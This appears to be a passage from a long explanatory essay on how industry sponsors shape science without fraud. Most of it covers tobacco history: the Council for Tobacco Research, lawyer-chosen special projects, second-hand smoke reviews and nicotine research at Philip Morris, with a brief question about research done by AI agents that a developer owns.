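# Industry-funded science and manufactured doubt: tobacco, lead, sugar and the research of AI companies

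## What industry-funded science is and how it can mislead without fraud

Industry-funded science is research that a company or trade association pays for, whether its own employees do the work or university scientists do it on a grant. Much of it is uncontroversial. Manufacturers test drugs, steel and brakes, and the public benefits. The difficulty arises when a study might show that a product harms people, because the funder then has a financial stake in the result. A sponsor is a company or trade association that pays for research and has such a stake, such as a floor varnish maker that commissions a study of whether the fumes cause asthma.

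A sponsor can shape what the public believes in many ways without inventing or falsifying data, which would be fraud. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on the subject and found that companies in eight sectors, including alcohol, mining, gambling and pharmaceuticals, used much the same methods. Many of these methods do not alter any published numbers. Together, they sometimes produce a measurable funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do. If eight in ten of a varnish maker's studies found its varnish safe and only three in ten university studies did, that gap would be a funding effect, though the gap alone would not show what caused it.

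### Why a company may learn of a harm first

Companies study their products to improve them, satisfy regulators and head off lawsuits, and they often notice problems before anyone else. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a manufacturer knows how its product works, employs the people most heavily exposed to it and hears from customers. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that the fibres damaged lungs, because their own workers fell ill. In the late 1970s, researchers at the oil company Exxon produced forecasts of global warming that later proved accurate.

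The varnish maker's response depends largely on what a remedy would cost. If the company can cheaply replace the solvent with another, it has good reason to do so and perhaps to advertise the change. If the varnish doesn't work without that solvent, the finding threatens the whole business. Even a suspicion is then a liability, because a study confirming it could end up in front of a regulator or a jury.

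### From first suspicion to regulation

Suppose a nurse at a varnish factory notices that the workers who spray the varnish wheeze more than the workers who pack the tins. A sponsor can intervene at each step between that observation and a rule limiting the fumes. Someone has to turn the observation into a research question, design a study and publish the result. Other scientists have to check the result, and a regulator has to decide that the evidence is good enough and that a workable remedy exists.

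The earliest intervention is agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions get money, data or staff and which go unstudied. The varnish maker might pay for ten studies of drying time and none of the varnish's effects on lungs. Agenda-setting is hard to detect afterwards because there is no suppressed result to find. It is also unavoidable in some form, since every funder has to choose. It becomes a problem when the only organization able to study a harm would also suffer from its discovery.

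A study's design can largely determine its result. A two-week trial of the varnish on healthy young volunteers would probably find no harm, and every measurement could be correct. Legg and colleagues describe a mining company in Papua New Guinea that underestimated the damage from its mine by not measuring certain variables and ignoring background levels of chemicals. They also describe a review of bisphenol A, a chemical in food-can linings, that the American Plastics Council paid for. The reviewers found no toxicity at low doses, but critics later objected that the review had included only a minority of the available studies.

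A sponsor can also influence what gets published. It can suppress a study, which means stopping, altering or withholding it because of what it found or might find. For example, the varnish maker's lung study shows scarring in the third month, and the research director cancels the fourth. Some sponsors restrict publication by contract. According to Legg and colleagues, gambling companies have required scientists to sign away their right to publish. A result the sponsor likes, on the other hand, may be published more than once. One trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a doctor reading the literature could easily have mistaken it for several trials.

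Research by a company's own staff carries limited weight with outsiders, which is one reason companies fund universities. The sponsor need not tell a grant-holder what to find. In industrial selection, it funds scientists whose honest methods or views already suit it, which helps them succeed and become more numerous. If one professor tests varnish on rats for a month and another follows floor-layers for twenty years, the varnish maker funds the rat study, which is less likely to detect long-term harm. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that this can bias a whole community without corrupting anyone in it, provided that scientists differ in their methods and institutions reward merit. Rewarding merit helps the sponsor because better-funded scientists publish more, win promotion and train more students.

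Holman and Bruner's medical example concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Companies funded studies that measured whether the heartbeat became regular, and the drugs did well on that measure. The researchers reported those results accurately, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients.

A sponsor may also pay for distraction research, which is sound research on other causes of a harm, meant to draw attention away from the product. The varnish maker could fund a laboratory to study dust mites, which really do cause asthma. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, cite Coca-Cola, which for decades funded and publicised research on exercise and weight. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised that campaign in 2017, it did not allege fraud or even bad science.

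O'Connor and Freeborn show why distraction research can mislead a rational reader. Someone who is sneezing and learns that the pollen count is high has less reason to suspect a cold, because the pollen may explain the sneezing. Similarly, an official who sees asthma rising and then reads convincing work on dust mites will tend to blame the varnish less, though the varnish does as much damage as before. The funder's purpose separates distraction research from ordinary science. A lung charity might have paid for the same dust-mite study without intending to distract anyone, so the study alone cannot show which kind of research it is.

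The cheapest method, selective sharing, requires no new research. The sponsor circulates only the honest results that favour it. Suppose there are forty small studies of the varnish, of which thirty find more wheezing and ten, by chance, do not. The maker posts the ten to every doctor in the country. Nobody has lied to the doctors, but they have a false picture of the evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a computer model in which this tactic alone could leave policy makers nearly certain of a falsehood while the scientists settled on the truth.

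Independent researchers can correct that picture only if they can get data. They could study varnish by recruiting floor-layers and testing their lungs. But when a product's records are on the maker's own computers, researchers may need the maker's permission, which can lapse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the social network X notified some academics that they had to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month.

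If an independent study appears anyway, the sponsor can attack it. Such attacks are hard for outsiders to judge because criticism is part of science and a company's experts are sometimes right. Legg and colleagues describe how a consulting firm reanalysed a study linking beryllium, a metal used in weapons, to lung cancer. After the firm's scientists changed some parameters, the rise in cancer was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. A disinterested statistician might have made the same changes, but the beryllium industry had paid for the reanalysis and used it to counter the evidence of harm.

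The argument at the last step is about how much evidence a regulator needs. In the 1990s, tobacco companies campaigned for a rule that regulators should disregard any exposure with a relative risk below two, meaning one that did not at least double the chance of disease. The relative risk of lung cancer from second-hand smoke is about 1.2. A relative risk of that size can still mean many cases. If 1,000 in every 100,000 people would get a disease anyway, it adds 200. European regulators never adopted the threshold, which would have excluded the evidence on second-hand smoke without anyone having to refute it.

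### Why doubt is enough

The regulator has to reach a standard of proof before acting, and the company can keep selling until then. To delay regulation, the company only has to persuade enough people that the next study might change the answer, without persuading anyone that the varnish is safe. Suppose the varnish earns $30 million a year and the maker spends $2 million a year on research and publicity. Five years of delay bring in $150 million for $10 million spent, even if the maker loses the scientific argument completely in the sixth year.

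Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a harm that a sponsor deliberately creates or prolongs. The varnish maker would be manufacturing doubt if it read its own lung study and then paid for advertisements saying that experts disagree. Tobacco executives described this approach frankly. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* includes a 1969 proposal from the files of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson that contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying body, wrote a memo describing a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute* reproduces part of the memo.

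Plenty of doubt is genuine, though, and a call for more research is often the right response to thin evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a recent case in which genuine and manufactured doubt are hard to tell apart: an article on AI regulation by seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Those ties are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they do not refute it. To call doubt manufactured, a critic needs to know what the sponsor already knew and what it was trying to do.

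### How historians know what sponsors intended

Companies rarely publish that information, so historians have depended on leaks and lawsuits. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers based on Brown & Williamson documents and related files, which came from an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former tobacco executive. Far more has come through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when a party must hand over internal documents. If a floor-layer with asthma sues a varnish maker, for example, the company has to give the floor-layer's lawyers its lung studies and the memos about them. Lawsuits supplied most of the tobacco archive, the UCSF Industry Documents Library, which holds 14 million documents.

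These files can show who knew of a result, when they knew, and what they proposed to do about it. According to *Implications of the tobacco industry documents for public health and policy* (2003), no other source offers the same information. The files are about as good as historical evidence gets on questions of knowledge and intent, because their writers did not expect the public to read them.

The surviving files are still an unrepresentative sample, partly because attorney-client privilege keeps some of them secret. This rule keeps communications with a lawyer for legal advice out of court. It would normally protect a memo in which the varnish maker asks its lawyer whether the fumes could lead to lawsuits. Under the crime-fraud exception, a company loses that protection if it used the advice to further a crime or fraud, so a judge could open the memo if the maker had asked how to backdate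 its lung studies. Privilege gives a company a reason to send awkward research through its legal department, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris files, notes that tobacco companies often claim it to avoid making documents public.

Documents are also missing because tobacco companies have a history of destroying them, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its own findings as conservative. Companies that were never sued may have left no public files, a weakness that *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* acknowledges in its own evidence. These gaps distort comparisons between industries. Legg and colleagues sorted the methods of influence into 19 types and found all 19 in tobacco but only 10 in gambling. They warn that the difference may reflect the shortage of gambling documents more than the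 conduct of gambling companies. The available documents can also make a company look worse than it was, because lawyers for the injured ask for the most damaging papers and writers quote the most damaging lines. A reader can then mistake the frankest memo for the view of the whole company.

A sponsor's boast does not prove influence, either, because people selling a plan have reason to exaggerate what it can achieve. The 1969 document was a proposal for advertising, and Panzer's memo was a pitch for a new publicity campaign. Weatherall and colleagues concede that action against smoking might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of ordinary life, even among doctors and legislators, and because tobacco companies gave heavily to politicians. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* examines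 how the companies lobbied one scientific committee. It documents extensive coordination among scientists, lawyers and executives, but states that the written record cannot show that their efforts changed the outcome.

### What open academic science is supposed to add

The usual remedy for a sponsor's influence is research the sponsor does not control. In open academic science, researchers have different employers and funders, and they are free to publish their own work and to criticise and repeat one another's. Three universities might test the varnish on separate grants, and the third might publish a paper showing that the first had measured the wrong dose. No single funder decides which questions go unasked. Results are harder to suppress when researchers are free to publish them, and others who criticise or repeat a study have a chance to catch a bad design or a lucky result.

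Universities often fall short of this. Journals prefer striking findings to null results, so many null results go unpublished even when no sponsor is involved. Researchers' careers depend on how many papers they publish, which, as Weatherall and colleagues argue, encourages small, cheap studies. Small studies are more likely to give wrong results by chance, and companies can then selectively share those results. Psychology and neighbouring fields have had a replication crisis, in which researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results.

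Research that appears independent can have undisclosed ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, using each journal's own time limit for disclosure. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a link to industry from the article itself in only 20%. Among papers with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with such a tie, and none of the published articles disclosed it. Readers cannot allow for ties they don't know about, though a past collaboration is not in itself a bias, and some questions about these platforms cannot be answered without the companies' data.

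Captured science is at the opposite end of a spectrum from open academic science. In captured science, a party with a stake in the answer controls the questions, publication or conclusions. Research on varnish fumes would be captured if everyone who studied them worked for the varnish maker and needed its consent to publish. Most fields fall somewhere between the two ends, and may move towards either one as funding and access to data change.

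AI developers could soon rely on research collectives, which are groups of many AI agents, perhaps with some humans, that divide up research and build on one another's results. For example, a thousand agents might split the work of testing whether their developer's chatbot makes its users lonelier. If that developer owns the agents, pays for the computers and decides what to release, will the agents' work resemble captured science or open academic science?

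## Tobacco: the research the industry paid outsiders to do

American cigarette companies began paying for outside research on a large scale in 1954, after several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces suspicion of a link to 1939, when the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on it. The studies of the early 1950s were stronger, and popular newspapers and magazines covered them.

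Some were case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed patients in London hospitals and published their first results in 1950. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. In 1953 an American team led by Ernst Wynder reported that 44% of mice developed cancer after the team painted tar from cigarette smoke onto their backs.

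These results left some room for doubt. The interviews could not rule out an unknown factor, perhaps a gene, that led people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and results from mouse skin might not apply to human lungs. Lawyers were still arguing fifty years later about when that doubt ended. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, filed in a fraud case against the companies, that scientists had established the link by the early 1950s. But the judge, Kessler (2006), found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 without producing a consensus, and that the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 expressed one.

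On that view, a scientist who doubted the link in 1954 could have been sincere and well informed. But Kessler also found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny a link they recognised in their internal documents.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of the six major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and called in John Hill, whose firm, Hill & Knowlton, was the most influential public relations firm in America. The historian Allan Brandt described the meeting on the podcast Bully Pulpit. Hill advised the executives not to rely on denial, because the public would see it as self-interested. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he thought demanding more science would work better.

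Hill distrusted advertising for the same reason. Brandt (2007) recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill had his staff look for scientists who already doubted the link, particularly critics of statistical methods and people with other theories of what caused cancer. This was close to industrial selection, because the companies only had to find the sceptics and give them money and an audience.

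On 4 January 1954 the companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It announced a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would pay for independent research into smoking and health. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the advertisement's assurance that the companies "always have and always will cooperate closely" with those protecting public health. Brandt points out that paying for research also implied that the existing studies were inadequate.

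### How the Council for Tobacco Research chose its grants

Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses and associations, including growers' cooperatives and warehouse owners, founded the Committee. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. In 1954, its first year, it was mostly a publicity operation. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry on a campaigning website, breaks down the $948,151 it spent that year. It spent a quarter on Hill & Knowlton, another quarter on advertising and most of the rest on administration, leaving $80,000 for scientific projects. This breakdown is a little unfair to the Committee, because the first grants went out only in the summer. By 1970 the annual budget was $3 million, and in 1997 the Council paid out more than $20 million in grants.

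Its first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a distinguished cancer geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Little believed that susceptibility to cancer was largely inherited and gave little weight to tobacco smoke as a cause. When a television interviewer asked him in 1955 whether anyone had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, he answered, "None whatever". His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes.

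The Council had no laboratories and gave grants to scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes. Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, gave the fullest defence of how it chose them in his 2005 testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He had worked for the Council for 21 years and was still its paid consultant, so he was not a neutral witness, but he supported much of his account with minutes and annual reports.

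In the 1990s, applicants first sent a short proposal, which three members of the Council's Scientific Advisory Board read. The members were outside scientists who had never worked for a tobacco company. Applicants who scored well submitted a longer version. Two members wrote detailed reviews of it, the full board discussed it, and every member rated it in a secret ballot. The scientific director then funded the applications with the best average scores, sometimes adjusting the order so that, for example, heart research did not crowd out lung research. McAllister compared this procedure with that of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, and the two were much alike.

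The companies kept some control. Their representatives sat on the board of directors and set the annual budget, and until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. McAllister testified that the directors did not choose grants, with one exception he knew of. In 1978 the directors authorised the Council's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legal powers, and for several years afterwards a lawyer who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the applications.

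The Council also would not pay for any research on how to design cigarettes or on whether some brands were more harmful than others. McAllister understood that the reason was antitrust law, which limits what competing companies may do together. That may well be true, but the exclusion still kept the industry's joint research body from investigating a question of obvious interest to smokers.

### How much of the research was about smoking

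In a 1998 deposition, the Council's president, James Glenn, admitted that only 10 of the 296 studies it funded in 1993 (about 3%) had anything to do with tobacco. Another of its research directors testified that in his ten years there he knew of no study that tracked smokers' health. Decades earlier, in 1960, Little said in court that the Committee had sponsored no epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations.

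According to SourceWatch, the programme's early projects looked for a third factor that might explain both smoking and lung cancer, such as personality, religion, war experience or heredity. One studied whether patients' handwriting revealed traits associated with the disease. When these projects failed to clear tobacco, the Council moved towards genetics, immunology, virology and cell biology.

McAllister denied that this work was irrelevant. He argued that by the mid-1980s scientists knew a good deal about what was in tobacco smoke and needed to understand the diseases themselves, so the most useful experiments would not involve smoke. He counted research on cancer, emphysema, heart disease or stroke as relevant if it dealt with disease processes associated with smoking. Nearly all of the grants were therefore relevant by McAllister's definition, but only a tiny proportion were by Glenn's.

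McAllister's argument has some scientific merit, but it does not fit the industry's promise to smokers in the 1954 Frank Statement, which was to help find out whether cigarettes were harming them. A study of how cells dispose of damaged proteins might help to cure cancer one day, but it could not help a smoker in 1993 decide whether to stop.

The Council did pay for some direct tests. In the 1970s and early 1980s it spent about $15 million on some thirty research contracts, mostly with commercial laboratories. Under a contract, unlike a grant, the funder chooses the research question. About $12 million went to one company, Microbiological Associates, which exposed mice to cigarette smoke to try to produce lung cancers like those of human smokers. In 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that contracts compromised the Council's objectivity. The Council's chairman replied that the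 advisory board reviewed them as closely as grants.

A contract gave the Council more influence over both the research question and the result. Freddy Homburger, a researcher in Massachusetts, exposed hamsters to smoke for the Council and found cancers in the larynx. He later said a Council official and a lawyer had pressed him to describe the growths in milder terms and warned him he would get no more money if he refused. The minutes McAllister cited show that the advisory board decided in October 1973 not to extend Homburger's contract, but the reason is not clear from them. If Homburger's account is right, the official and the lawyer tried to suppress a finding, which is more serious than choosing which topics to study.

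### The case for the grantees

The Council's grantees were often excellent scientists. Between 1954 and 1999 it gave 1,335 grants to about 1,200 investigators at some 300 institutions. In total it spent about $317 million on research, which led to at least 6,400 publications. Seven grantees won Nobel Prizes, including Harold Varmus, who studied how healthy cells become cancerous and later directed the National Institutes of Health. More than half of the publications also acknowledged money from government agencies or public health organisations, so the Council was often backing people whom disinterested funders had also chosen.

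Researchers could take the Council's money and still believe that smoking kills. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the Council's grantees for a paper published in 1991, the great majority of those who replied said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. Some of the Council's money also helped to make the case against cigarettes. It had paid for part of a survey of more than 6,000 articles on tobacco, and the Surgeon General's committee used that survey as a basic reference for its 1964 report. The committee thanked Little, Hockett and several grantees by name.

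In 1987 Kenneth Warner asked the 13 members of the advisory board whether smoking caused lung cancer. Six said yes, and the other seven refused to answer, even anonymously. One member said they were "terrified" to speak publicly because they might be drawn into lawsuits.

All this is strong evidence that the grant programme was not simply a way to buy false results. It is weaker evidence against agenda-setting, which does not require false results. The advisory board could rank only the proposals it received, and biochemists who needed money for biochemistry had no reason to propose a survey of smokers' health. Each could do honest work and publish all of it while the programme as a whole produced little evidence about cigarettes.

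The companies also benefited whatever the scientists found, because they could point to the spending itself. An unnamed Philip Morris executive called the Council an industry "shield" and wrote that continued research would show that the companies did not consider the case closed. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson and later the Council's chairman, described it as the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy". In 1984 the industry boasted that only the federal government had committed more to research on smoking and health. Funding a Nobel laureate's work on cell proteins made that boast more impressive, even if the laureate never spoke about tobacco.

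A 1978 memo records American Tobacco's view that the Council needed to be more politically oriented and to find sceptical scientists. Judge Lee Sarokin later cited the memo as evidence that the companies manipulated the Council. It also suggests that the advisory board had not been choosing sceptics. The industry already had another way to fund research that would help it in court.

### Special projects, where lawyers chose the scientists

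From 1966 the Council also administered "special projects", which bypassed its advisory board. Kessler's judgment describes them in detail, and SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* reproduces many of her findings.

Special projects began with the needs of the industry's lawyers. In January 1966 the lawyer John Russell told the president of the cigarette company Lorillard that lawyers and Council staff were working on a master plan for research. The plan had three categories: "adversary needs" (such as lawsuits and hearings in Congress), "defensive needs" and basic research.

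Outside law firms then looked for suitable scientists and submitted proposals to the general counsels (chief in-house lawyers) of six cigarette companies. In 1978 William Shinn, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, recommended a set of projects to them and stressed "the importance of developing witnesses". Scientific reviewers had no part in the decision. For projects paid for through one of the lawyers' accounts, a company that did not reply by the deadline counted as agreeing.

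The money came from the Council's special projects fund or from accounts that the law firms ran. One of these accounts, Special Account No. 4, paid the fees and expenses of expert witnesses from 1969 to 1989. At a meeting in 1978, lawyers advised those present to discuss the account's details by telephone, not in writing.

The companies could read papers and statements before the scientists sent them to journals or regulators. The scientists might then testify in court or before Congress. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, quoted some of them in press releases as independent experts without mentioning who had paid them. A member of Congress could hear a professor testify, read a press release quoting the same professor, and take both as signs that scientists were really divided.

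Special projects cost about $18.3 million between 1966 and 1990, less than 6% of what the Council spent on its ordinary programme over its lifetime. Most grantees had nothing to do with them, but a few scientists received large sums. Theodor Sterling's firm received $2.5 million for six projects between 1981 and 1988. The court's list of people and organisations paid through Special Account No. 4 includes the psychologist Hans Eysenck and Darrell Huff, who wrote *How to Lie with Statistics*. Being on the list shows only that a person or organisation was paid, although SourceWatch introduces it by accusing the scientists of faking results. Some entries are not scientists, and one is an engineering firm.

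*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) reached similar conclusions from the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, well before Kessler's judgment. It compared the industry's public account of how it selected research with confidential reports and memos between its lawyers, and found that scientific merit played little part in the choice of outside projects. The companies used the results to gain good publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco and to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly. These findings contradict McAllister's account less than they seem to, because scientists could award the ordinary grants by secret ballot while lawyers picked the special projects under the same organisation's name.

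Lisa Bero, who worked on the 1995 analysis, gives examples of the projects in a later chapter, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Law firms funded distraction research on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might explain illnesses that others blamed on smoking. The lawyers' involvement let the companies claim attorney-client privilege over the results.

*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* draws a stronger inference from the lawyers' role in steering scientists away from certain lines of research. It argues that a company that truly disbelieved the charges against smoking would have had no reason to fear new studies. The argument is persuasive but not quite conclusive, because a sincere sceptic might still worry that a jury would misread an ambiguous result. The evidence from the companies' own laboratories, covered in the next section, leaves less room for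 that explanation.

### "Doubt is our product"

The industry needed to publicise doubt as well as pay for it. In 1954 the Committee sent an 18-page booklet to 176,800 doctors and 15,000 members of the press. The booklet quoted three dozen authorities who questioned the evidence against smoking or blamed something else, such as air pollution or vehicle exhaust. Staff had found the quotations by searching a large library of medical papers for inconclusive or contrary results. The booklet was an early example of selective sharing. Hill & Knowlton also published a newsletter, which ran the headline "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", according to The Parrot and the Igloo.

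The best-known statement of the method is in a 1969 proposal found in Brown & Williamson's files and usually attributed to John Burgard, a marketing executive at the company. The proposal was for a publicity campaign to persuade ordinary people that the case against cigarettes was still unsettled. It called doubt the company's product because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. It added that the company could offer no more than doubt, since nothing it knew would support a claim that cigarettes were good for people.

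The memo is damaging because in 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report, its writer treated the evidence as an obstacle to sales. However, the memo does not show that anyone altered a study.

### Second-hand smoke

In the 1970s the industry faced a new threat, the possibility that smoking harmed non-smokers. Such harm would make it harder for the companies to present smoking as a personal choice. It would also justify bans in offices, restaurants and aircraft, and people who could not smoke at work would buy fewer cigarettes. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run answer was "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful".

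In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist, published one of the first large studies to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. His cohort study followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years and compared their deaths from lung cancer according to how much their husbands smoked. Wives of men who smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, or who had given up, were about 1.6 times as likely to die of lung cancer as wives of non-smokers. Wives of men who smoked 20 or more a day were about 2.1 times as likely. The rise in risk with the husband's smoking made chance a less likely explanation.

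The Tobacco Institute publicised a critique by the statistician Nathan Mantel, who said that Hirayama had made a mathematical error. Mantel's name is on SourceWatch's copy of the Special Account No. 4 list. That does not make his criticism wrong, but a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote in a memo that same summer that the industry's own consultants thought Hirayama was right and Mantel was mistaken.

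Two other objections were more serious. A husband's habit is a crude measure of how much smoke his wife breathes, and some wives who called themselves non-smokers may have smoked. The industry commissioned a study of Japanese couples to support the second objection. Peter Lee, a British statistician and industry consultant, published the results in 1995. Eiji Yano, a Japanese scientist who had worked on the study, later published his own account and called Lee's paper misleading.

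The Council's special projects included many studies of second-hand smoke in the 1980s. One, on how to measure people's exposure, had a budget of $855,000, according to Frontline's *Science to Order*. The industry also recruited consultants abroad. Notes of a meeting in London in February 1988 describe a plan for teams of scientists in every major region, organised by a local scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive".

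That year Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its name did not mention tobacco, and it funded work on many indoor pollutants, which helped the industry by making cigarette smoke one problem among several. Like the Council, it chose projects in two ways. Scientists reviewed most applications, but tobacco executives could approve "special-reviewed" projects themselves. In a 1996 paper, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined the Center's awards from 1989 to 1993. About $11 million had gone to peer-reviewed projects and $4 million to special-reviewed ones. The special-reviewed projects were more likely to concern second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position.

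The industry's criticisms of other people's research were sometimes correct. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s, the companies attacked its choice of studies and its statistics. Bero, a critic of the industry, accepts that some of the objections were valid and that the agency improved its report in response. She adds that the volume of comments probably delayed the report. Of these two effects, only delay was clearly in the companies' interest.

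### What separated the reviews that found harm from those that did not

By the mid-1990s, doctors and officials could find review articles that disagreed about whether second-hand smoke harms health. To learn why, Barnes and Bero gathered 106 reviews on the subject, published between 1980 and 1995, for a 1998 study. Assessors who did not know the authors' names rated the quality of each review, and Barnes and Bero checked separately whether any author had ties to the tobacco industry.

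| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that second-hand smoke is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known tie | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it had been peer reviewed. Of the factors they tested, only ties to the industry predicted a review's conclusion. The odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two reviews with industry ties found harm, but even its lower end is a very large difference.

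Reviews with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find no harm (94% compared with 13%). The BMJ news article *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for reviews with industry ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94, which fell to 88.4 after adjustment for other factors.

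The study could not show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have hired people who already thought second-hand smoke was harmless, as Hill had recommended in 1953. Either way, readers of the literature would get the same distorted picture, and most could not have corrected for it because about three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funders.

Some researchers doubted the danger before they received industry money. In *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (Quillette, 2023), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat recalls an early study in which he and his colleagues saw no clear association between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. They drew no conclusion because they had few cases and expected any effect to be small. In 2003, Kabat and James Enstrom published a much larger study of Californians, using data that the American Cancer Society had begun collecting in 1959.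 They found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from lung cancer or heart disease. The Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for the last stage of the study.

Critics, including the Cancer Society, replied that the data could not support the conclusion. The researchers had little information on who was exposed to smoke after 1972, and in earlier decades smoke was so common that many people married to non-smokers had breathed a lot of it. This objection would apply whoever had paid for the study. Small effects are also hard to establish. A large European study published in 1998 found a 16% higher risk of lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, but the increase was not statistically significant on its own. The case for harm rests on many studies, including research on heart disease and on children's lungs.

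### After the Council

In 1998 the companies agreed, in settlements with US states, to close the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. By then universities had begun to reconsider taking the industry's money. When reports of the special projects reached the University of Minnesota that year, the dean of its public health school told the Minnesota Daily that people saw the money as "somewhat tainted". The damage to the Council's reputation also affected scientists who had won its ordinary grants in fair competition.

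Kessler's 2006 judgment barred the American companies from recreating the three bodies in form or function, but it did not end industry research. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* examines how British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have since taken part in scientific conferences. Both now sell e-cigarettes or devices that heat tobacco without burning it, so they have a commercial interest in showing that these are safer than cigarettes.

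In 2017 Philip Morris International promised the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for twelve years. The foundation had its own board and said it set its own research agenda. Many public health groups refused to work with it and compared it to the Council. The comparison is imperfect, because the foundation openly accepted that smoking kills, and smokers who switch completely to a less harmful product may well benefit. But the foundation still depended on a company with new products to sell. The two ended their agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the industry.

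## Tobacco: the findings kept inside the companies, and how courts released them

In March 1980 William Dunn, who ran the psychology group at the cigarette company Philip Morris, wrote down the industry's position when the families of dead smokers sued. The industry maintained that the companies knew of no relationship between smoking and disease, and that their laboratories did no biological work. The next month Victor DeNoble, a psychologist Dunn had recruited, arrived at the company's research centre in Richmond, Virginia, to build a laboratory for testing nicotine on rats.

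### Rats that worked for nicotine

DeNoble later described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, as a government witness in the racketeering case that Judge Kessler decided. Philip Morris had shut his laboratory, which could have biased his account, but the company's own reports and letters support much of it.

Philip Morris wanted a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. The company assumed that people smoked mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and DeNoble never heard anyone there seriously dispute this. His group tested several hundred candidate chemicals. To judge them, the group needed a reliable measure of how much a rat wanted nicotine itself.

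The group ran a tube into a vein of each rat and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other pumped a dose of nicotine through the tube. If a rat presses the nicotine lever more and more often, and keeps doing so, the drug is a reinforcer, meaning the rat will work to get it.

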